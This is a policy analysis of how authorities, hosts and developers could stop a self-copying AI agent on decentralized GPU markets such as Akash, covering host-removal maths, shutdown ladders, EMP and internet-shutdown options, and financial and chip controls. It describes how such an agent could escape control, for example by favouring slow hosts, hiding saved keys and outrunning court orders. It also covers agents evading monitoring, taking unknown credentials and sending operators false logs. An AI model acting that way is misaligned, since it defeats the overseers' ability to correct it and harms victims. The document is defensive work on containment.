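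The effects of takedowns are often temporary. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of networks that deliver malware, cites research in which most takedowns had little remaining effect after six weeks. DanaBot, malware that steals banking details, came back after nearly six months, according to TechRadar's *DanaBot malware returns with a vengeance, targeting Windows devices*. At the rates in the worked example, a line of copies that lost 95% of its members would take 30 days to regain its former size. But botnets usually recover because a person rebuilds them, so their recovery times are weak evidence of how quickly an agent could recover by itself.

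### Where the comparison with botnets fails

Malware needs so little hardware that it can run unnoticed on a television box or a webcam, with the victim paying for the electricity. A large AI model needs several scarce, expensive GPUs. CrowdStrike estimates that Sality's main malware stole about $150,000 in cryptocurrency over eight years, which would not pay for one year of the eight H100s that a trillion-parameter model needs.

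The hardware gap is smaller for an agent that pays a provider to run its model, since the agent's own program might run on modest hijacked devices. But if all the copies use the same provider, that provider can stop them all at once.

Agents have an advantage over most botnets because they don't need orders. CrowdStrike isolated Sality's machines without removing the malware, and warned that anything already installed was still active. This worked because the operator could no longer give those machines new tasks. An AI agent chooses its own next step, so a copy that had lost contact with the others could keep defrauding people. To stop it, defenders would have to reach its machine, its model or its money.

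Arrests may also achieve less against a fully self-sovereign agent than against a botnet. Kelihos, another botnet without a central server, was designed in response to earlier takedowns. Defenders took over its last version in April 2017, when police in Spain arrested its operator, according to CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER*. A botnet's operator has to keep finding customers and repairing the system. An arrest ends that work, but a fully self-sovereign agent would do the work itself.

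Sality's flaw went unfixed for two decades because its operator couldn't update it. An agent able to rewrite its own program might notice copies disappearing and fix the cause within days. It might also introduce a new fault in the attempt, which every copy that adopted the change would share.

### How fast hosts would have to act

A line of copies shrinks if the average copy disappears before it has made one replacement. Suppose a share *c* of hosts cooperate and remove a copy after *D* days, while the rest take *R* days. If a copy needs *T* days to make another, defenders win when:

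(*c* × *D*) + ((1 − *c*) × *R*) < *T*

*D* and *R* are measured from when the copy starts, so they include the time needed to notice the harm, find the host and wait out any notice period. Akash had 61 active hosts in June 2026. The table assumes that copies spread evenly among them and that a free machine is always available.

| Time for a copy to make another | Removal by cooperating hosts | Removal by other hosts | Cooperating hosts needed, out of 61 |
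|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1 day | 10 days | 34 |
| 5 days | 1 day | 37 days | 55 |
| 1 day | 6 hours | 10 days | 57 |
| 1 day | 6 hours | 37 days | 60 |
| Any | Any | Never | 61 |

Akash's rules could allow an Identified host 37 days after a complaint. If copying takes five days and the slower hosts take 37 days to remove copies, about 90% of hosts must remove them within a day of the copies starting for takedowns to keep pace. If the slower hosts take only ten days, 56% is enough. Speeding up the slower hosts can therefore help as much as persuading many more to act within a day.

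Assuming that copies are spread evenly across hosts overstates the defenders' chances, because an agent could favour the hosts where its copies last longest. But those hosts have limited room. A typical Akash host has about two idle GPUs, so even if it never removed anything, it would probably hold only one or two copies of a small model and none of a trillion-parameter one. Defenders could confine the copies to such hosts but not eliminate them.

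Much less cooperation would be enough to shut down an agent running a trillion-parameter model. If Akash had room for only four copies and removal took one day on average, a lineage that started with all four and made copies every five days would die out in a little over two days. Even if removal averaged ten days, the lineage would probably die out within a few months, unless someone restarted it or it found GPUs elsewhere.

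Defenders can't realistically remove machines fast enough to stop a small agent with plenty of money, because it can rent a replacement within minutes of losing one. They would have to cut off its access to its wallet or its model, or get hosts to refuse it new leases.

Akash's deadlines require only a reply, so its hosts don't promise anything close to one-day removal. The deadlines also start only when someone complains, and by then the agent may have been copying itself for days.

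## What governments and companies can do when no operator can stop an agent

When an agent's operator can't stop it and its hosts are slow to act, only AI developers, other companies and governments still have options. Developers can act fastest, but only on systems they control.

### What developers can switch off

Axios reports that OpenAI's staff must pause a model's suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. They can't pause an agent program on a stranger's machine, but if the program uses an OpenAI model, the company can cancel the agent's access key. Neither measure works against an agent that runs on an open-weight model.

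OpenAI aims to create "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would act without waiting for staff to decide, but they would also stop some harmless work before anyone had checked it. Anthropic has concentrated on whether its monitors detect sabotage. The testing organisation METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which have not yet been fixed.

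Businesses that deploy agents can buy a similar tool. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's entire account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the shutdown works even if the agent tries to evade it. That claim is plausible for passwords and access keys the business issued, but not for wallet keys the agent generated itself on a rented machine.

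### A ladder that ends at the power grid

If the developer can't stop an agent, authorities might consider cutting the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this quickly within the law.

They arrange the possible responses as a ladder and put cutting the power last because it is the least precise and most costly.

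| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, cancelling credentials | Developer, cloud company | The agent has credentials or accounts nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
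| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchange points, data-centre landlords | Many companies have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

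Colgan and colleagues see signs that agents in testing may already be able to evade monitoring. Agents have also acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

They illustrate the ladder with an imagined agent that a mid-sized firm has adapted from a licensed closed model for commercial cyber operations. The agent runs on leased machines in a shared data centre, and the licence gives the model's developer no control over the agent. Over several weeks it breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account. It extracts payments that it labels consulting fees, and sends the firm false logs so that nothing looks wrong.

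Several failures have to coincide before anyone needs to cut the power. The developer may be unwilling or unable to act, the agent may have compromised the monitoring, or officials may not agree in time that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues argue that this combination is more likely than it might seem, because a capable agent could cause all of these failures itself by deceiving or coercing the people in charge. This is a good reason not to multiply the separate probabilities, but it applies only to an agent that is already very good at deception.

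The white paper identifies five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty finding the agent, backup power on the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. If private companies refuse to act, the realistic option is to go to court. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that US electricity rules weren't written with an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site in mind, and that an agent might copy itself elsewhere while a court was deciding.

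It is possible to disconnect a large site from the grid quickly. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) describes data centres removing three gigawatts of demand within seconds from PJM, a large grid in the eastern United States. But losing grid power doesn't necessarily stop the computers. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running. Savalia expects mandatory rules soon that would make data centres stay connected through disturbances, so grid regulators are currently trying to prevent sudden disconnections.

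Colgan and colleagues criticise existing policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI system instead of how to carry out that decision. The criticism seems fair, but their paper describes the problem without proposing a solution. It also covers only US authority and leaves out international coordination.

Its most important limit here is the assumption that the agent can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept that shutting down an agent probably won't work if it can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order. A small agent with money and a saved copy of its memory may be able to move that fast, since a new lease on Akash takes minutes. An agent with its own trillion-parameter model might not, because so few hosts could run it.

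### What decentralized hosting changes

Decentralized hosting makes an agent harder to detect mainly when the agent also runs on open weights. In that case, no developer sees the model's reasoning, and the host may see only that a machine is busy. If the agent uses an inference service, the service can still monitor the text it handles. Shutting down the model also depends on who controls the weights, regardless of where the agent program runs.

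Cancelling credentials still works for anything a company issued, but not for the wallet keys that may control the agent's leases.

A host on a decentralized network can unplug one computer without the delays of shutting down a large data centre, but stopping an agent with copies on ten hosts is harder because every host must act. If each host independently has a 95% chance of complying in time, the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

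A large data centre may have many routes to the internet, whereas a computer in someone's home usually has one provider. That provider can disconnect the home, but this also cuts off everyone who lives there. If an agent runs on computers in ten homes, it is hard to identify them all and reach ten providers, perhaps in ten countries.

Cutting grid power would work better against a home computer than a data centre, because few homes have a generator. But it would rarely be sensible, since anyone who knew the address could ask the owner to unplug the machine, and police with a warrant could seize it. *there may be powerful ai safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that controls on energy are most relevant where AI depends on large, concentrated and visible infrastructure. A scattered group of small hosts does not fit that description.

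Decentralized hosting also complicates the legal distinction between loss of control and misuse. Colgan and colleagues separate the two because misuse involves an owner whom authorities can order to act. An anonymous criminal who releases an agent on a permissionless market is misusing it, but no court can order them to act until someone identifies them.

### Planning before an emergency

Governments would have to make several decisions before using any of these powers, and most have not settled how they would make them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no common framework for recognising a loss of control and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. It recommends shared definitions, regular exercises, channels for whistleblowers, and better tracking of computing resources.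 It also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent, so they treated identifying the attacker as urgent. A permissionless network would make that harder, since investigators may be able to trace a lease only to a wallet. Many participants thought current capabilities were insufficient. The sessions show how difficult officials find such decisions, but they did not test whether a real agent could spread as widely as the exercise assumed.

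An early-warning system could give officials more time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes borrowing a method from intelligence agencies, whose analysts watch for agreed signs of an approaching threat. On a public ledger, one such sign might be a single wallet funding a growing number of tenants who all rent similar machines. But legitimate customers also automate their leases, so someone would still need to investigate each alarm.

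Existing reporting laws mostly cover AI developers. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare several of them:

| Rule | Incident | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
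| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

At the illustrative rates used earlier, a line of copies would grow by about 22% in two days and 65% in five, so the deadlines are short enough to help against slow copying. But the deadlines apply to developers, who may not know about an agent running their open weights on someone else's machine. China's guidelines divide an emergency into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues focus on the first two, and want developers to commit in advance to safeguards that take effect when a model becomes dangerously capable.

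*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes between containment and neutralisation once an emergency has begun. Containment deprives the AI of the infrastructure it needs, while neutralisation prevents it from returning when that infrastructure is restored. Gruetzemacher imagines an agent that hides pieces of its weights on many consumer devices, along with a small program that reads the news and restarts the agent once authorities relax. On a compute market, a saved copy of an agent's memory and keys could serve the same purpose. It would be much easier to hide than the weights of a large model, and if those weights are open, anyone can download them again.

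Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes. The mildest stays within a single facility, the next restricts infrastructure such as cloud regions or networks, and the most severe shuts down critical infrastructure such as power. The threshold for using each response should roughly match the damage that response would cause. He expects a large jump between the first two classes, because an incident that spreads beyond one data centre will probably reach more than two or three.

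This scheme doesn't suit decentralized hosting. An agent with copies on ten small hosts isn't confined to one facility, but stopping it might take only ten small actions, without restricting critical infrastructure. Authorities who planned only for the two extremes might do too little or far too much. Gruetzemacher considers a swarm of modestly capable agents spread across clouds and consumer devices, and warns that authorities may struggle to reach consumer systems.

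That swarm is the closest these proposals come to addressing decentralized networks. None of them is about compute markets or specifies who would contact the markets' hosts, how quickly, and under what law.

### Electromagnetic pulses and internet shutdowns

The most extreme proposals are meant for an AI that has already spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, considers three options that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice.

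One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, producing an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics below by creating high voltages in wires and antennas. At its strongest, the pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But a building with metal walls and no windows would weaken the field tenfold. The strongest effects of each detonation would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching the whole mainland United States with them would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations.

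Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for success could be met. The pulse would have to harm the AI more than it harmed the people fighting it, and other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating against what looked like an attack. Home computers might be more exposed than machines in solid data centres, but they are spread over a much larger area. Decentralization would therefore require more detonations and increase the damage to everyone else.

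Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States could try to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. Most lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies of the addresses expired, but an AI that had saved the addresses itself might not need to look them up. Authorities could also try to make the largest networks withdraw the routes that carry traffic between them, but many of those networks are outside the United States.

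According to Vermeer, physically disconnecting the whole internet quickly enough to help would be impossible. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though private links and satellites would remain.

A partial internet shutdown would affect some agents on decentralized networks more than others. Pooled inference over the internet would slow or stop, and an agent program would lose access to its model if the two were on different networks. An agent with its own model on one machine could keep running but would have trouble reaching victims, receiving money or starting copies elsewhere. Vermeer stresses that a shutdown would only contain an AI, and people would still have to eradicate it without using the internet.

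Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the machines a rogue AI was using and compete with it for computing power, while a hunter-killer AI would search for the rogue AI and delete it. Both are speculative, and either might escape control. Vermeer says it is uncertain whether they would work against a sophisticated opponent. On a compute market, tools like these would also damage innocent tenants' work unless they could tell one encrypted workload from another.

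He concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable and that prevention and advance planning are essential. The three options would also be far too drastic to use against an agent committing fraud from a few rented gaming GPUs.

### The law on compute sellers, money and chips

More modest measures could target what such an agent buys. Their legal status varies a great deal.

| Measure | United States | European Union |
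|---|---|---|
| Identifying customers who rent computing power | The Commerce Department proposed a rule for foreign customers in January 2024, but had not finalised it when the 2023 executive order on AI ended in January 2025 | The AI Act places no such duty on compute sellers |
| Making hosts act on notices | Federal notice rules cover narrow subjects, such as copyright and intimate images | The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to accept notices of illegal content and decide on them in a timely way |
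| Freezing stablecoins | The GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires issuers to be able to carry out lawful freeze orders, from January 2027 at the latest | Issuers need authorisation, and freeze orders come from sanctions law and national courts |
| Checking customers at exchanges | The Bank Secrecy Act requires exchanges to run checks against money laundering | Exchanges must identify customers and, since December 2024, send identifying details with transfers |
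| Verifying the location of chips | The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require it for export-controlled chips | The AI Act contains no such requirement |

Rules on money are much further advanced than rules on computing power. New US legislation may also be difficult to pass. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports a survey of 24 US experts on 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. They were not optimistic about most of the measures and became more sceptical over the survey's three rounds. But the survey was done in January and February 2025, so it is weak evidence of what Congress might do in 2027. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control already appears in California's law, the EU's code of practice and a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

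### Identifying tenants and notifying hosts

A customer identification rule would make it harder for an agent to rent machines under its own name, because it has no identity documents. It would also help investigators connect leases that now look unrelated. If one person's identity were used for ten leases with ten hosts, investigators could find all ten and know whom to question. The rule wouldn't stop an agent from renting machines with stolen documents or through a willing human.

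The 2024 US proposal defined computing services so broadly that, on its face, it could have covered someone renting out a single graphics card. Requiring every such host to inspect passports would work poorly, because most hosts would do it badly and tenants would have to trust many strangers with their documents. An approved company could instead check a tenant once and issue a signed credential, which hosts would accept without seeing the passport. That would protect privacy better, but it would let the company exclude people from the network.

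Limiting the rule to large customers would reduce the burden on everyone else. At the Akash prices used earlier, eight H100s cost about $15,700 a month and an RTX 3090 costs about $115. A threshold of $10,000 a month would apply to an agent running its own trillion-parameter model, unless the agent split its spending among several wallets. It would exempt almost everyone renting a gaming card, but also any agent that needed only a small model. The rule could cover those agents only if it also covered students, hobbyists and small businesses, including people with good reasons to hide from their governments.

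Requiring hosts to respond to notices would burden lawful users less, because it would affect only tenants someone has complained about. It would also go further than the voluntary moderation Akash's developers have planned. The EU's Digital Services Act probably covers many hosts already, since it applies to cloud services that store customers' information. It is less clear whether an agent program that commits fraud counts as illegal content, and a host might reasonably want a court to decide.

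The duty would be more useful with a deadline and protection for hosts who comply. A law could require a host to suspend a workload within 24 hours of a notice backed by specified evidence, such as bank records that match the machine's activity, and to preserve the tenant's data while a court or regulator reviewed the case. Under the same law, complying would not count as breaking a notice agreement with the tenant. An innocent tenant would then lose time but not their work. The duty would apply only after somebody noticed the harm and traced it to a host, and a host in a country without such a law could ignore the notice.

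### Freezing an agent's money

A stablecoin issuer can freeze tokens worldwide without finding the agent's machine, so freezing is one of the few measures that could stop all of an agent's copies at once. It works best on an agent that keeps its savings in one wallet and doesn't expect a freeze. An agent that has already exchanged its stablecoins for AKT or bitcoin loses nothing. Even after a freeze, leases the agent has already paid for continue until the escrow runs out.

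Freezing tokens can also harm people who are wrongly accused. A business whose tokens are frozen may be unable to pay its staff while it appeals. A short emergency freeze that expires unless a judge confirms it would limit this harm and still interrupt an agent that pays for compute by the hour.

Exchanges could also discourage hosts from renting to an agent by refusing tokens that came from its wallet once that wallet was flagged. An agent that receives tokens directly from customers or victims may never need an exchange, but most of its hosts do. The ledger shows which tenant paid which host, so exchanges could identify the agent's rent payments, and refusing them would make them worth less to the host. Unlike a ban on the network's whole token, this would not affect most tenants and hosts. But a host who did not know what the tenant was doing could lose legitimate earnings, so exchanges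 should refuse only payments made after a public warning.

### Controls built into chips

Location verification is meant to catch smuggled chips. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Because signals have a maximum speed, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

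Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Comparing reply times from several servers can narrow the area. This may be enough to show that a chip has left the country it was sold to, but it doesn't reveal the chip's street address or what the chip is running.

A chip location check would do little to stop an agent by itself. It could help authorities work out which country's courts had jurisdiction over a host, if the check covered the host's chip. An agent running on an older gaming card would probably escape it. Lawful owners would lose little privacy if the check revealed only a country, but more if it became a way to track individuals.

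A stronger proposal would let authorities stop chips from working. Axios describes a 2024 plan by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that run only with a valid operating licence. Decentralized ownership would not prevent this, because the control is built into the chip. But to stop one agent, authorities would have to know which chip it was using or withhold licences from many innocent owners. The think tank says that today's versions need hardening against sophisticated attackers and that countries with access to the chips would have to cooperate. Millions of chips without the feature would also remain in use for years.

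### Whether rules would drive agents out of sight

Critics can object that all these rules would push agents towards hosts who are harder to find. Akash at least has a public ledger, known hosts and a company that serves many of its customers. If strict rules drove tenants away from Akash, some would make private arrangements with hosts who keep no records, and investigators would lose evidence they have now.

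But less visible hosts are also harder for an agent to find and trust. They may have less hardware, charge more, or steal the agent's money, and every extra search delays the next copy. In the earlier example, a line of copies grew because each copy started 0.2 new copies a day and faced a removal rate of 0.1 a day. If a rule cut the rate of new copies by more than half, the line would eventually die out even if takedowns were no faster.

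But if the hidden hosts made copies take twice as long to remove, the removal rate would fall to 0.05 a day, and the rule would have to cut new copies by more than three-quarters to have the same effect. A rule that only delayed an agent by a few minutes while it tried a second seller would cut new copies by far less and could leave defenders worse off.

The objection is therefore strongest against identity checks that apply to one kind of network while ordinary GPU sellers still accept anonymous customers. It is weaker against identity checks on all large rentals, because an agent that needs eight data-centre GPUs has few places to run unnoticed. It is weakest against duties to act on notices, which barely affect lawful tenants until somebody complains and so give them little reason to leave.
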